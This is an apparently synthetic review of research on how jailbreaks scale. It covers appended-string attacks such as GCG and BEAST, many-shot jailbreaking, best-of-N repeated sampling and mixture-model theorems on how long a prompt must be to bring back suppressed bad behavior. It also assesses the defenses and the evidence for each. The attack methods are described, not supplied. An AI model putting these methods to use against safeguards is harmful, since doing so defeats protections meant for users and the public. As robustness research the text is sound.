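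The paper attributes the 3-billion-parameter model's lead over the 7-billion-parameter model to its extra layers. But the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models have the same number of layers and the same m, and the one that does better with four examples does worse with eight. In another family, Cerebras-GPT, a model with 24 layers did worse than one with 12, which the paper attributes to diminishing returns from depth. If extra layers can go with either more or less tolerance, neither result is much evidence for the theory.

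Every model that the paper lists as able to do the task has an m of 64 or 128. With four examples, the average tolerance is 0.26 for models with an m of 64 and 0.37 for those with an m of 128, which is close to the predicted ratio. But tolerance ranges from 0.20 to 0.60 among the models with an m of 128, and these models are also larger in other ways. Two values of m are also too few to determine the shape of a curve.

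The models that couldn't do the task, including all those from the BLOOM and OPT families, had tolerance scores near zero. This follows from the definition of tolerance, because a model that is less than 70% accurate with correct labels has no tolerance. Their scores are therefore not evidence about robustness, but they contribute to the paper's correlation of 0.90 between tolerance and accuracy with correct labels.

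The paper also reports a slope of 0.276 against total parameters, with an R² of 0.999. This fit uses only three models, the Qwen2.5 models up to 3 billion parameters with four examples. Fitting the rounded values in the table gives a slope of 0.25 and an R² of only 0.77.

The test may not measure robust learning. A tolerance of 0.60 means that the model still labels texts correctly when most of its examples are wrong. A model that learned the task from those examples would tend to give reversed answers, so this one was probably relying on what it already knew about safe and unsafe texts. That may be useful in practice, but the theory is about models that learn the task from the prompt.

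*Bigger Is Safer* presents the experiment as a qualitative stress test, and it is at most that. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model was more tolerant than the two smaller ones, which agrees with the predicted direction. But the experiment provides almost no evidence for the square-root relationship, and Howe and colleagues had already found in experiments with classifiers that even the direction varies from task to task.

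### Adversarial training that carries over to new tasks

Kumano asked whether a transformer adversarially trained once can be robust on tasks it was not trained on. The examples in the prompt are clean, and the attacker may change only the query, within a limit. Each task is a two-class Gaussian mixture with its own directions, set by a random rotation, which the transformer has to infer from the examples.

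The best robust weights for such a mixture are again (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean and Σ describes the noise. With enough examples, one linear layer can produce a multiple of μ. Each further layer can multiply by Σ once more, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ. If the noise has r different levels in the directions where μ is nonzero, r layers are enough to compute the best weights.

Kumano proved that adversarial training finds them. After adversarial training on T tasks, a deep enough linear transformer with N examples in its prompt has a robust error within order 1/√T + 1/N of the best possible. If r is 2 or more, standard training leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and examples. The number of prompt examples needed for robustness grows as √d, the same rate Schmidt and colleagues found for training data.

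In simulations with 100 coordinates and r = 10, a ten-layer model with adversarial training came very close to the best possible robust error, while one with standard training remained far from it. A two-layer model did nearly as well as the ten-layer one, so the depth in the theorem is sufficient but not always necessary.

Kumano then trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention on photographs and tested them on classes that were absent from training:

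| Image collection | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

As predicted, robustness improved on unseen classes and ordinary accuracy fell. These results are better evidence than the simulations, because neither the data nor the attention met the theorem's assumptions.

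Apart from the rotation, the theorem's unseen tasks have the same mean and noise as the training tasks, whereas a new style of jailbreak may differ much more from anything in a chatbot's safety training. The theorem also assumes clean examples, so it doesn't cover the attack in Anwar and colleagues' proof, which needs to change only one example.

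## A theorem about attack length tested on five chat models

In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with a few altered examples also protected small transformers against larger numbers of them. A similar effect would be useful against jailbreaks that append a string of tokens to a harmful request, because adversarial training takes longer with long strings. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked how long the training strings must be to protect a model against longer ones. They derived an answer for a linear transformer and tested it on five chat models.

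### The regression stand-in

The simplified prompt consists of N clean examples of a regression task, followed by M more examples whose inputs the attacker has altered, and then the query. The attacker can move each of the M inputs by up to ε and tries to maximize the squared error on the query. M represents the length of the appended string. Its value is M_train during training and M_test when someone attacks the finished model.

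Length matters because the limit ε restricts how far each altered example can move the prediction, so the attacker needs more of them to do more damage. Without a limit, altering one example is enough to force any prediction from a linear transformer.

To connect this with text, Fu and colleagues represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the token. Swapping one token for another always moves this list by a distance of √2, so a limit on distance makes some sense even though text is discrete. They acknowledge that the attackers' aims differ, since a jailbreak has to produce specific harmful content, while the attacker in the regression task only needs to cause any large error.

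### From the training problem to the bound

The worst alterations depend on the transformer's weights in a complicated way, so Fu and colleagues replaced the true loss of adversarial training with a surrogate, a simpler formula whose value is never lower than the true loss. Minimizing the surrogate limits how high the true loss can be, but the weights that minimize the surrogate may not minimize the true loss.

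The solution is easiest to follow when the d input coordinates are independent and have variance 1. The trained transformer then predicts s times the average of yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q) over the examples in the prompt, which is still one step of gradient descent. Training only has to choose s, and the surrogate becomes:

surrogate loss = 2d × [(g + P)s² − 2s + 1]

with P = ε²d × (M_train/(N + M_train))²

For long prompts, g is slightly above 1. The loss is lowest at s = 1/(g + P), so P acts like the penalty in ridge regression, and training on longer attacks increases the penalty.

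As long as the altered examples are few compared with the clean ones, P grows roughly as M_train². Once P is much larger than g, s shrinks as 1/M_train². The attacker can move the prediction by an amount roughly proportional to s × M_test, and squaring this gives an error proportional to M_test²/M_train⁴. The square root in the final result comes from this ratio, which stays constant when M_train grows as the square root of M_test.

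Fu and colleagues' general bound has this as its last term. It assumes that ε grows as √d and that neither attack is much longer than the clean part of the prompt:

error under attack ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test²/M_train⁴)

The O(·) notation omits constant factors. Only the last term depends on the attack lengths, and it contains the fourth power of √M_test/M_train, so the paper treats this ratio as the quantity that controls robustness.

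| Training length | Attack length | √M_test/M_train | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 2.19 | 23 |
| 20 | 120 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 400 | 1 | 1 |

If protection depends only on the ratio, training at length 20 protects against attacks of length 400 as well as training at length 10 protects against attacks of length 100. A defender facing attacks four times as long would only have to double the training length.

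The assumption about ε fits poorly with how Fu and colleagues represent tokens. In their representation, d is the vocabulary size, which is in the tens of thousands or more for these chat models, while ε stays at √2. Fixing ε makes the last term larger by a factor on the order of d, so the guarantee is much weaker, although the ratio still holds.

### How much the bound guarantees

Before Fu and colleagues simplified the bound, it had exact constants, so it is possible to check how closely it follows the ratio. Suppose there are 20 coordinates and ε is √20, about the length of a typical input. The full bound then has these values:

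| Clean examples, N | Trained at 10, attacked at 100 | Trained at 20, attacked at 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 240 | 108 |
| 400 | 450 | 1,095 |

The ratio is 1 in all four cases, so the two columns should match. Instead they differ by a factor of more than two, and which is larger depends on N. The rule describes how one term grows, up to constants, and those constants matter at realistic lengths.

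The bound is also very loose. The variance of y in this example is 20, so a model that ignores its prompt and always predicts zero has an average squared error of 20, whatever the attacker does. The theorem's bound is always more than twice the variance of y, which is too high to guarantee that the trained transformer does better than that model.

The adversarially trained transformer nearly ignores its prompt. With 100 clean examples, s is 0.83 without adversarial training and 0.08 after training at length 20, so its average prediction on clean prompts is only 8% of the right value. If adversarial training worked in roughly the same way in chat models, they would resist jailbreaks by answering hardly any requests, which would make them nearly useless.

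### The test on chat models

The five chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Fu and colleagues trained six versions of each model, using an automated attack called GCG to generate strings of a different length for each version, from 5 to 50 tokens. Each of the 125 training steps used 8 requests with attack strings appended and 56 ordinary instructions. The researchers then attacked every version with GCG and four other attacks that append strings, at eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. The six training lengths and eight attack lengths gave 48 results for each combination of model and attack.

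Each result is an attack success rate on 100 harmful requests. The model answered each attacked request ten times, and the attack counted as a success if a judge model labeled any answer harmful.

For GCG, the correlation between the success rate and √M_test/M_train ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 across the models. For BEAST, an attack not used in training, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.68, and the lowest figure, for Llama-3-8B, was not statistically significant. In slides about the work, Fu and colleagues write that experiments on five models and five attacks "demonstrate" the correlation. That claim is too strong, because for Llama-3-8B only GCG showed a clear correlation, and the figures for the other four attacks ranged from −0.12 to 0.26.

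Some of the correlations were weak because adversarial training cut the success of two of the attacks to nearly zero in most cases, leaving almost no variation for the ratio to predict. For BEAST, which was more successful, Fu and colleagues suggest that training against a single attack may not prepare a model for others. When they trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B against BEAST instead, the ratio correlated strongly with the success of both BEAST and GCG, so the pattern isn't limited to one training attack.

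The significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 48 results for each combination of model and attack are far from independent. They come from six trained versions of the model, each tested eight times on the same requests.

Training on short strings worked well as a defense. Training at length 20 reduced the success rate of every appended-string attack by at least 30%, including attacks six times as long. It took 11 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours at length 50. The quality of the models' ordinary answers fell, but a judge still preferred them to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, about half the time or more. The chat models became robust while losing far less function than the regression model did, which suggests that adversarial training changed them in a different way.

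Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't append a string, on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. One places the request inside a fictional scene, and training on strings of length 20 or more stopped it completely. The other has a language model reword the request repeatedly. Its success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 53% after training at length 5, and to 55% after training at length 50. The theorem doesn't cover rewording, and the length of the training strings made no consistent difference to this attack's success.

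### Whether the evidence supports the square root

The theorem predicts that longer strings in training make a model more robust and that longer attacks are more successful. Most people would have guessed both without a theorem. The theorem adds that attack length matters only through its square root.

A high correlation is weak evidence for that shape, because success rates that tend to rise with the ratio would also rise with many other combinations of the two lengths. The theorem doesn't predict a straight line either, even if it is read as a forecast. Its last term grows as the fourth power of the ratio, and the theory has no way to convert squared error into an attack success rate, which can't go above 100%.

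Results that Fu and colleagues published for a larger model, Vicuna-13B, make it possible to compare the ratio with simpler predictors. They trained one version at length 5 and another at length 20, and attacked both with GCG at the same eight lengths. Success against the first version rose from 11% at the shortest attack length to 68% at the longest. Against the second, it stayed between 6% and 12%. The 16 success rates have the following correlations with four possible predictors:

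| Predictor | Correlation with attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Square root of attack length, divided by training length | 0.97 |
| Cube root of attack length, divided by training length | 0.97 |
| Attack length divided by training length | 0.90 |
| 1 divided by training length | 0.78 |

The ratio of the square root of the attack length to the training length predicts success rates better than the plain ratio of the lengths. Training at length 5 against attacks of 20 and training at 20 against attacks of 80 have the same plain ratio, but the success rates were 30% and 6%. Training at 5 against attacks of 5 has the same square-root ratio as training at 20 against attacks of 80, and the success rates were closer, at 11% and 6%. With only 100 requests, that smaller difference could easily be chance.

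But the cube root fits just as well, so these results don't single out the square root. In the last row of the table, a predictor that leaves out attack length reaches a correlation of 0.78, about the same as the lowest GCG correlation among the five smaller models. The correlations in the main experiment may therefore be weak evidence for the predicted effect of attack length. This comparison uses only 16 results from one model, but Fu and colleagues could repeat it with all 48 results for each of the smaller models.

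Attack length may have little effect once the training strings are moderately long. After training at length 30, GCG's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 11% with the shortest attack strings to 1% with the longest, and against Mistral-7B it fell from 11% to 5%. The theorem's bound rises with attack length, but these results don't refute it, since the error can fall while the bound rises. The theorem also assumes a perfect attacker, and an automated search may do worse on longer strings. Still, a forecast based on the ratio would have wrongly predicted that success would rise with attack length.

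A better test would compare very different pairs of training and attack lengths for which the square root of the attack length, divided by the training length, is the same. One example is training at 10 tokens against attacks of 100, and training at 20 against attacks of 400. Researchers could also fit a curve to the shorter attacks and use it to forecast the success of the longer ones. The experiments stopped at 120 tokens, so they did not include the long attacks for which the square root would be most useful to a defender.

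### A follow-up on continuous attacks

*Understanding and Improving Continuous LLM Adversarial Training via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) applies similar mathematics to a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. A language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In continuous adversarial training, developers alter the embeddings directly instead of searching for harmful strings of tokens. It isn't obvious why this should help against attackers who can only type, because typed text can't produce most of the altered embeddings.

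The paper proves that, for linear transformers, an upper bound on the error under attack falls as developers allow larger alterations in training. It presents this as a clear explanation of why the method protects against typed jailbreaks. As with attack length, a falling upper bound doesn't show that the error itself falls in linear transformers, let alone in a chat model.

The paper's other result is more useful as a test. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the conversion from tokens to embeddings stretches different directions. This suggested adding a term to the training objective that takes the singular values into account. In experiments on real language models, the extra term improved the balance between robustness to jailbreaks and usefulness. It could have helped for reasons unrelated to the theorem, but the theory did lead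 to a change in training that worked. The experiments don't test the square-root rule, which concerns the number of altered tokens and not the size of the alterations.

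## Mixture models of how prompts change behavior

Mixture models describe a language model's output as a blend of sources, some well behaved and some not, in proportions that depend on the prompt. They treat an attacker's added text as evidence that shifts this blend, whereas in Fu and colleagues' theorem the added text distorts a calculation. Mixture models suit jailbreaks in ordinary language better than regression does, because they need no limit ε on how far an attacker may alter the input. They also give an estimate of how long a prompt has to be before a model misbehaves.

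### A prompt as evidence

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, and a base model can continue a courteous letter or a hateful rant in the same vein. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. They group the sources into a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊. The probability that the model gives to a whole text is then:

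P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, which safety training is supposed to make very small. A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

odds of bad to good after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A reader can reason the same way when guessing which of two journalists wrote an unsigned column. If one of them contributes rarely but is much ruder than the other, a few rude sentences are enough to make that journalist the likely author.

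The theorem also requires the components to differ by a minimum amount. If the prompt consists of sentences drawn from the bad component, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) must grow by more than β per sentence on average. Roughly, each sentence then multiplies the odds by at least e^β.

For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α (using natural logarithms) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With log 1/α = 24 and β = 8, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 3,000:

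| Sentences from the bad component | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 26 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 9 million |
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 99.97% |

A developer who tested this model with prompts of up to two sentences would see almost no bad behavior, but three-sentence prompts would produce it half the time.

### The length theorem

Wolf and colleagues score behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The theorem gives a prompt length that is enough to bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

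After n sentences from the bad component, the odds of good to bad are at most about (1/α) × e^(−βn). It is enough for these odds to fall to ε/4, and solving for n gives:

sufficient length = (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β

With the same α and β, and with ε = 0.1, this is (24 + 2.3 + 1.4)/8, or about 3.5 sentences. If safety training made the bad component a million times rarer, log 1/α would rise by 13.8, and the attacker would need only about 1.7 more sentences. Training that suppresses a behavior without removing it therefore gives little protection against longer prompts.

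Some common safeguards only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If a developer generates 1,000 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the formula gains a term of log 1,000, which adds less than one sentence in this example. Fixed safety instructions at the start of the prompt add a number of sentences roughly proportional to their own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so an attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

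### The test on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a stand-in for the bad one. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, to express the bad side of a trait such as agreeableness. They then fed the copy's text to the original chat model one sentence at a time.

After each sentence, the researchers measured how much less probability the chat model gave to the copy's next words than the copy did. The theory predicts that this gap, on a logarithmic scale, starts near log 1/α and shrinks by about β per sentence until it is close to zero. A line fitted to the first three sentences implied that the components would have equal weight after about three sentences. They also labeled the chat model's answers good or bad by hand, and its behavior deteriorated after a similar number of sentences.

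This predicts a value, but the test was easier than it sounds because the researchers took α and β from the same model's response to the same kind of text, over the range where its behavior changed. The agreement shows that the probabilities and the answers changed together. To forecast the value, the researchers would have had to estimate α and β beforehand or from a different model.

The format of the text also mattered. In one format, text from a fine-tuned copy made the chat model misbehave. In another, the chat model stayed well behaved, and Wolf and colleagues used it as their stand-in for the good component. They therefore treated the same model as the whole mixture in one experiment and as one of its components in another. This is consistent with the theory if α and β differ between the two formats, but the theory provides no way to know their values in advance.

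For the pretrained version of Llama 2, the estimated β was only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the value for the chat model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior both rarer and easier to distinguish from good behavior. These effects could cancel each other out. For example, if training raised log 1/α from 5 to 25 and β from 1.6 to 8, the bad component would be nearly 500 million times rarer, but the two components would still reach equal weight after about three sentences. The evidence for the conjecture is thin, because the two versions of the model also received the text in different formats.

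### When the theorem applies

Any probability distribution over text can be split into a better-behaved component and a worse-behaved one, so treating a language model as a mixture of the two assumes very little. The theorem relies on two stronger assumptions, that the worse component keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt and that it stays distinguishable from the better one as the text grows longer.

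The theorem doesn't apply to a model without such a component. A model can lack one even if it gives every string of text some probability above zero, as language models normally do. For example, it might have a tiny chance of producing one harmful sentence and then reliably return to good behavior. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't rule out a model that starts a harmful answer and then breaks it off.

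The theorem describes the model's own output, so it doesn't apply to a system in which a separate filter blocks harmful answers. It also doesn't give an outsider a way to find the prompt, because the proof uses sentences drawn from the bad component, which an attacker normally can't sample. However, the Llama experiment suggests that an imitation of that component can be good enough.

### Long prompts full of examples

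During 2023, developers greatly lengthened the prompts their models could accept, which made a larger test possible. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested long prompts containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On the tasks tested with Anthropic's Claude 2.0, 5 examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. Others had already studied prompts with a few examples, but Wolf and colleagues' theorem predated these measurements and correctly predicted that behavior suppressed by training would return as the prompt grew.

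The amount of text was much larger than the Llama estimates would suggest. If each example multiplied the odds of the bad component by 3,000, five examples would overcome a starting weight of 1 in 200 quadrillion. Either the bad component of Claude 2.0 had an even smaller starting weight, or each example was much weaker evidence than a sentence in the Llama experiment. The second explanation seems more likely, since another model had written the examples and they may not have resembled anything in Claude's bad component.

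Anil and colleagues also found that examples from a single harmful topic failed to bring back bad behavior on a different topic, whereas examples from a range of other topics succeeded. This is hard to explain with a theory that has only two components, because any harmful example should strengthen the one bad component. A mixture with many components can explain it, because narrow examples would strengthen only the component for their own topic. But if we group those components into one, the group no longer meets the theorem's requirement that the bad component behave badly after every prompt.

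The shape of the curve was a power law. For n examples, Anil and colleagues found:

−log(probability of a harmful answer) = C × n^(−s) + F

C sets the starting height, s is the speed of learning from examples, and F is the floor. If F is zero, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, with its intercept set by C and its slope by s. A simple mixture model predicts that the curve approaches its floor much faster than a power law does, because once the bad component dominates, each further example shrinks the good component's weight by the same factor.

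Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer of them. In this case, size made models more vulnerable. The universal law of robustness does not predict this, because it concerns how smoothly a model can fit its training data.

### A Bayesian law for the whole curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the whole curve from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a behavior has a prior weight ρ, and that its source gives each example of it a probability of P⁺, while the alternative source gives the same example a probability of P⁻. After n examples, the weight of each source is proportional to its prior multiplied by its probability per example to the power n. To find the probability of one more example, multiply each weight by that source's probability, add the results and divide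 by the total weight:

probability of the behavior = [ρ(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ)(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ(P⁺)^(Kn) + (1 − ρ)(P⁻)^(Kn)]

The derivation treats all the examples as identical. Real examples contain many tokens and differ in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues added the constant K, which they call the efficiency.

With made-up values of P⁺ = 0.9, P⁻ = 0.01 and K = 0.035, the law gives these probabilities:

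| Examples in the prompt | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 40 | 32% | 1.0% |
| 80 | 90% | 21% |
| 120 | 90% | 89% |

Making the behavior a thousand times rarer delays its return by about 44 examples but doesn't lower the level it eventually reaches. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, as in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

### How well the law predicts

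Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on synthetic text from five random processes, so they knew the true sources and their weights. They fitted the law to the start of each curve, used it to forecast the rest, and compared its forecasts with those of formulas that don't come from Bayes' rule. The table gives the average error for models with 3 to 16 layers, as a fraction of the average measured probability.

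| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian law | Power law | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law made the best forecasts when there was very little data, which is when a forecast is most useful. Its advantage over the power law disappeared once the researchers fitted both to a tenth of the curve.

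They then fitted the formulas to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average error in fitting the whole curves, rather than forecasting them, was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.160 for the logistic curve, so the theory did not improve accuracy.

The average also hides a large difference between tasks. With Llama 3.1 405B, the Bayesian law's error was 0.015 or less on yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism, but 0.35 on harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. Across the seven models, the HarmBench error ranged from 0.19 to 1.21, and an error above 1 is larger than the average of the quantity the law was predicting. For these requests, the researchers measured only the probability of a fixed opening phrase that signals compliance, not whether the model then gave a harmful answer.

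Arora and colleagues write in their abstract that Bayesian laws "accurately predict" when suppressed behaviors return. The results support this for the synthetic text. They support it for the personality questions only as a description of curves already measured, and they don't support it for harmful requests. The researchers are more careful about the underlying theory and don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other formulas fit equally well.

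They do claim that instruction tuning changes only how likely a behavior is before any examples are given, and not how readily examples bring it back. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning lowered the prior weight of unsafe behavior, but with enough examples the weight still rose almost to 1. But the fits don't show that tuning changed only the prior, because the other fitted constants changed too. On HarmBench, the efficiency K rose from 0.015 to 0.035 after tuning, while on the three personality tests it fell by more than half. K is hard to interpret alone, because the evidence from each example also depends on P⁺ and P⁻.

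In the synthetic experiments, a little fine-tuning on one of the five sources mostly changed the models' priors, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before the other sources were suppressed. With more training, the models also became worse at predicting the suppressed sources. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts changed what the models had learned about all five sources, including the preferred one.

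### Evidence that accumulates more slowly

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, changed the law so that later examples count for less. They also varied the model's internal activity by adding a fixed pattern to it with strength m, a technique called steering. Their formula for N examples is:

log odds of the behavior = b + a × m + γN^c

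The constant b represents the prior, and c is below 1. If c were 1, every example would add the same amount of evidence, as in the simple mixture.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to five sets of yes-or-no personality questions, with up to 128 examples. Its predictions for data left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. It also predicted the number of examples at which the behavior became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers left out some steering strengths but not the longer prompts, so the test shows that prompts and steering combine as the formula predicts, but not that short prompts can be used to predict behavior in long ones. The formula also fits average behavior better than individual responses, and the researchers tested only small models and behaviors with two possible states.

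In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues had allowed for evidence to accumulate more slowly. If the evidence from n sentences grows as β × n^c with c above zero, a long enough prompt still succeeds, but making the bad component rarer gives more protection. With c = 0.5 and the same α, β and ε as before, the sufficient length is about 12 sentences instead of 3.5. Making the bad component a million times rarer raises it to about 27. A developer deciding how far to suppress a behavior would therefore need to know c as well as α and β.

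*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing explanation that doesn't use Bayes' rule, in which harmful examples act like a temporary round of fine-tuning. As the researchers added examples, two models' internal representations of the same harmful request moved step by step toward those of harmless requests. A Bayesian account would also predict a gradual shift, so this observation doesn't decide between the two explanations. The formula derived in the paper also averages the effect over the examples, so it doesn't explain why more examples should have a larger effect.

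### Whether training can change the slope

Anil and colleagues found that training increased the number of examples needed to bring a behavior back but did not stop examples from doing so. Ordinary safety training raised the intercept of the power law but left the slope about the same, and so did training on harmless responses to prompts of this kind. In Bayesian terms, training had reduced the behavior's prior weight without reducing the evidence in each example. The researchers warned that flattening the slope might be difficult without also damaging the model's useful ability to learn from examples.

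Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some in which the model responded properly after many bad examples. In a test of whether examples could make the model insult the user, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer made insults more likely. With 48 examples in the prompt, the share of appropriate answers on this test rose from 3–4% to 97–100%, depending on the judge. On one set of harmful requests, it rose from 54–56% to 98%.

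After fine-tuning, the model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before and refused fewer harmless requests. In side-by-side comparisons, though, judges preferred the original model's style in ordinary conversation.

This result is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that each sentence from the bad component keeps adding evidence for that component. The result suggests that training can make this assumption less accurate for a particular kind of prompt. If a model learns that a user's examples of bad behavior have no bearing on how it should respond, adding more of them should make little difference.

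Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to varying the format of the fake conversations in training, but it may matter as much that they tested only within the range of prompt lengths they trained on. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with as many as 49 or 65 and tested with no more than 48. A flat slope within the training range doesn't show that the slope stays flat beyond it. For the set of harmful requests where some slope remained, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks would start to work again in prompts about four times longer than the model could accept. Researchers could test that estimate on models with longer context windows.

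## Statistical models of repeated attack attempts

An attacker whose request fails can try again. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so a later attempt may succeed, and software can make thousands of attempts. Each attempt starts afresh, unlike the examples that accumulate in a long prompt. Statistical models of this process have an advantage over most of the earlier theories because their main variable is the number of attempts, which researchers can count without having to decide what ε means for text.

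### Averaging over requests

In the simplest model, each attempt at a given harmful request has a fixed chance p of success, independent of the other attempts, so the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) with p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% within 90 attempts and 98% within 400, although the language model is equally vulnerable on every attempt.

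Some requests are harder than others, so the share of requests on which every attempt has failed is an average:

refused share after k attempts = average over requests of (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a third of the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a third have 1% and a third have 0.1%. The share of requests refused every time is 75% after 10 attempts, 42% after 100 and 12% after 1,000. This share falls exponentially within each group, but the overall decline looks gradual because most requests in the easiest group succeed first, followed by those in the harder groups. By 10,000 attempts, nearly all requests in the hardest group have succeeded too, and the overall share still refused is about 0.0015%.

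For the gradual decline to continue, there must always be some harder requests left. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is near 1 if p is far below 1/k and near 0 if p is far above it. The requests that remain after k attempts are therefore roughly those with p below 1/k. If the density of p near zero is Cp^(b−1), their share is proportional to (1/k)^b. The full calculation gives the same exponent, with a constant Γ(b) that depends only on b:

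∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

The refused share then follows a power law. With b = 0.5, for example, halving it takes four times as many attempts.

### Reported power laws and an exception

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which each of 159 harmful requests was attempted up to 10,000 times. For most of the models tested, the negative logarithm of the attack success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. Once most requests have succeeded, this quantity nearly equals the share of requests still refused.

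Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the result with the averaging argument in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. In the same data, the quantity fell exponentially for each individual request, and only the average followed a power law. They proved that a density of the form p^(b−1) near zero produces a power law with exponent b and that, under mild conditions, no other form does. The fitted exponents for text ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. Halving the quantity would take about 15 times as many attempts against Gemini 1.5 Pro and about 4 times as many against GPT-4o mini.

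Llama 3 8B was the exception, because the success rate of attacks on it rose faster than any power law would. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request succeeded at least once within the permitted number of attempts, so the data contained no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise.

This explanation came after the measurements. If attempts are independent, the distribution of p determines the curve, so the agreement between the two mainly confirms that the attempts behaved like independent draws. The argument doesn't explain why p has this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers take more interest in neat patterns such as power laws. If benchmark design is the reason, the exponent depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model.

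### Why the decline can become exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived one formula for both kinds of curve. They consider the chance that a single answer is safe, which is 1 − p, and assume that across requests it can approach but not exceed e^(−μ). They also assume that the share of requests within a small relative distance of this limit grows as the distance to the power ν. For large k, this gives:

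refused share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

If μ is zero, some requests have almost no chance of success, and the formula reduces to the power law, with ν in place of b. If μ is above zero, every request has some minimum chance of success, and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With μ = 0.01, this factor is 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00005 after 1,000.

Halder and colleagues also propose a mechanism based on a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet. In this model, many tiny magnets point up or down and pull on one another in conflicting ways. The system has many low-energy arrangements, which form clusters called basins. In the analogy, each arrangement is a possible answer, the request sets the strengths of the pulls, and lower-energy answers are more likely. The researchers label some basins unsafe.

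An attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls the system toward the unsafe basins. If the field is weak, some requests stay almost perfectly safe, and the chance that every attempt fails declines as a power law in the number of attempts. If the field is strong, every request has a minimum chance of an unsafe answer, and the decline becomes exponential.

The measurements showed the same contrast between a strong model and a weak one. Under attack, the refused share stayed close to a power law for a model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo 4.5, but fell much faster for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly consistent behavior in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. But the formula follows only from the assumption about the upper limit, so a good fit is not evidence that language models resemble spin glasses.

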